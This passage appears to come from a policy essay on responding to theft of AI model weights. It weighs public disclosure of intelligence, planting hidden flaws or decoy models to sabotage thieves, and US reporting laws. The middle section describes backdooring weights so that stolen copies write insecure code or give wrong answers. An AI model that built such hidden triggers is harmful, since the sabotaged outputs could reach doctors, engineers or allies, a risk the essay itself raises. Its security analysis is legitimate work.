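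Russia's visible preparations near the border gave the Americans a partial cover story. Dylan and Maguire point out in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* that the army's field hospitals and bridging equipment left little doubt about its purpose. Outsiders could check much of the warning against satellite photographs sold by private companies. Nobody can photograph a stolen model running in a data centre, so a government that announced that a rival had one would have to reveal more of its secret evidence or ask people to take its word.

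After the false claims about Iraq's weapons, many people would hesitate to do that. Pfaff and Ripley recommend releasing only high-confidence judgements, along with the important caveats. Russia's invasion confirmed the warnings about Ukraine within months, but no comparable event would settle whether a Chinese laboratory had stolen weights.

Publication is also more useful against a plan than against a completed theft. Russia could still have called off the invasion or dropped a staged attack once everyone expected it, but exposing a thief doesn't erase what it learned from a stolen file. Publication might work better if officials learned that the thief was about to use the copy, for example to attack hospitals, because the targets could prepare. Even then, privately warning the hospitals might provide most of the benefit with less risk to the source.

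### Planting flaws in a model

Weiss's idea could in principle work for AI. A developer could hide a flaw in a model so that a stolen copy would pass the thief's tests and later write insecure code or give wrong answers to certain research questions.

Some developers may already be trying something like this against distillers. Lohn testified in April 2026 that leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models that tried to copy its product. He cited a 31 March post by Alex Kim about the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. His testimony is second-hand evidence that the routine existed, and it does not show that the routine ever damaged a rival's model. A routine in the software around a model also would not affect someone who copied only the weights.

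Timing is the main obstacle to sabotaging stolen weights. The CIA could plant flaws after it learned of the thefts because Line X kept ordering more goods. A thief who has copied a model's weights needs no further deliveries, and the developer can't change the thief's copy. The developer must therefore plant the flaw before the theft, or plant it in whatever the thief might steal next.

To prepare for the next theft, the developer could leave a decoy, a deliberately damaged model, where a thief is likely to look. Confirming the earlier theft would help a great deal, because the developer could use evidence of which server the thief entered and which version he wanted to decide where to put the decoy and what to call it, much as the CIA used Vetrov's list to decide which products to alter. The developer would also have to leave the old route open, or appear to, while moving the real weights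 somewhere safer. If it publicly accused the thief, he would probably stop trusting anything he found there.

The decoy would have to be good enough to pass inspection. A former KGB officer told The Moscow Times that his service thoroughly checked the Western equipment it bought. A thief could similarly test a decoy by comparing its answers with those of the public model. A much worse decoy would fool him only briefly, but one that matched the real model on every test would give him most of what he wanted.

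A flaw hidden in the real weights avoids this problem, but the developer's customers would be using the same weights. Suppose the flaw is meant to activate only when a thief runs the model, but also activates by mistake in one of every million customer requests. A service that answers a billion requests a day would give a thousand sabotaged answers a day, some of them perhaps to doctors or engineers. An attacker who discovered the trigger could also activate the flaw on purpose. The developer could put the flaw only in stored copies and keep it out of the version it serves to customers, but its staff would then have to make sure they never deployed a stored copy by mistake.

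The damage could also spread beyond the thief. A rival might give the stolen model to companies or hospitals that did not know where it came from. Oleson writes that the French were upset at the recklessness of the American operation when Weiss briefed them. An AI developer could expect similar anger from allies if sabotaged code from a stolen model ended up in their power stations.

A developer may get some of the benefit without planting anything. Chinese officials already worry about hidden triggers in foreign models. If that worry makes a thief spend three months testing a model that is useful for six, he loses half his advantage. Hinting that stolen copies contain traps could add to the delay, but it would also give honest customers a reason to distrust the model they pay for.

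### Who has to be told

The law also limits secrecy, though less than one might expect. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most capable models, but Lohn described the laws as making "generic demands for incident reporting".

SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovered a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service might not have to report it as one. The law also exempts these reports from public-records requests, so filing one would let more people know about the theft without making it public.

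New York's deadline is shorter. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. That is very little time to find out whether a report would endanger an agent abroad.

Investors may have a stronger claim to be told about the theft than either state. A company listed on an American stock exchange must normally disclose a serious cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material (important to investors). The theft of a leading developer's best model would very likely qualify. The attorney general can delay the disclosure if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, but only for a limited time. A government that wants to keep a theft secret should therefore bring in the Justice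 Department before it warns a listed developer, because the warning may lead the company to decide that the theft is material, which starts the four-day period.

American intelligence agencies have no matching duty to tell a developer that a rival has its weights. Their "duty to warn" directive covers threats to people's lives. Pfaff and Ripley describe a proposal from a RAND commentary to extend it to cyberattacks and the theft of intellectual property, which would include stolen weights. Lohn suggests that CISA might be able to order AI developers to report breaches, as the government already regulates the cybersecurity of pipelines and railways. Reporting to a federal agency would let officials compare the developer's evidence with secret intelligence before anyone else heard of the theft.
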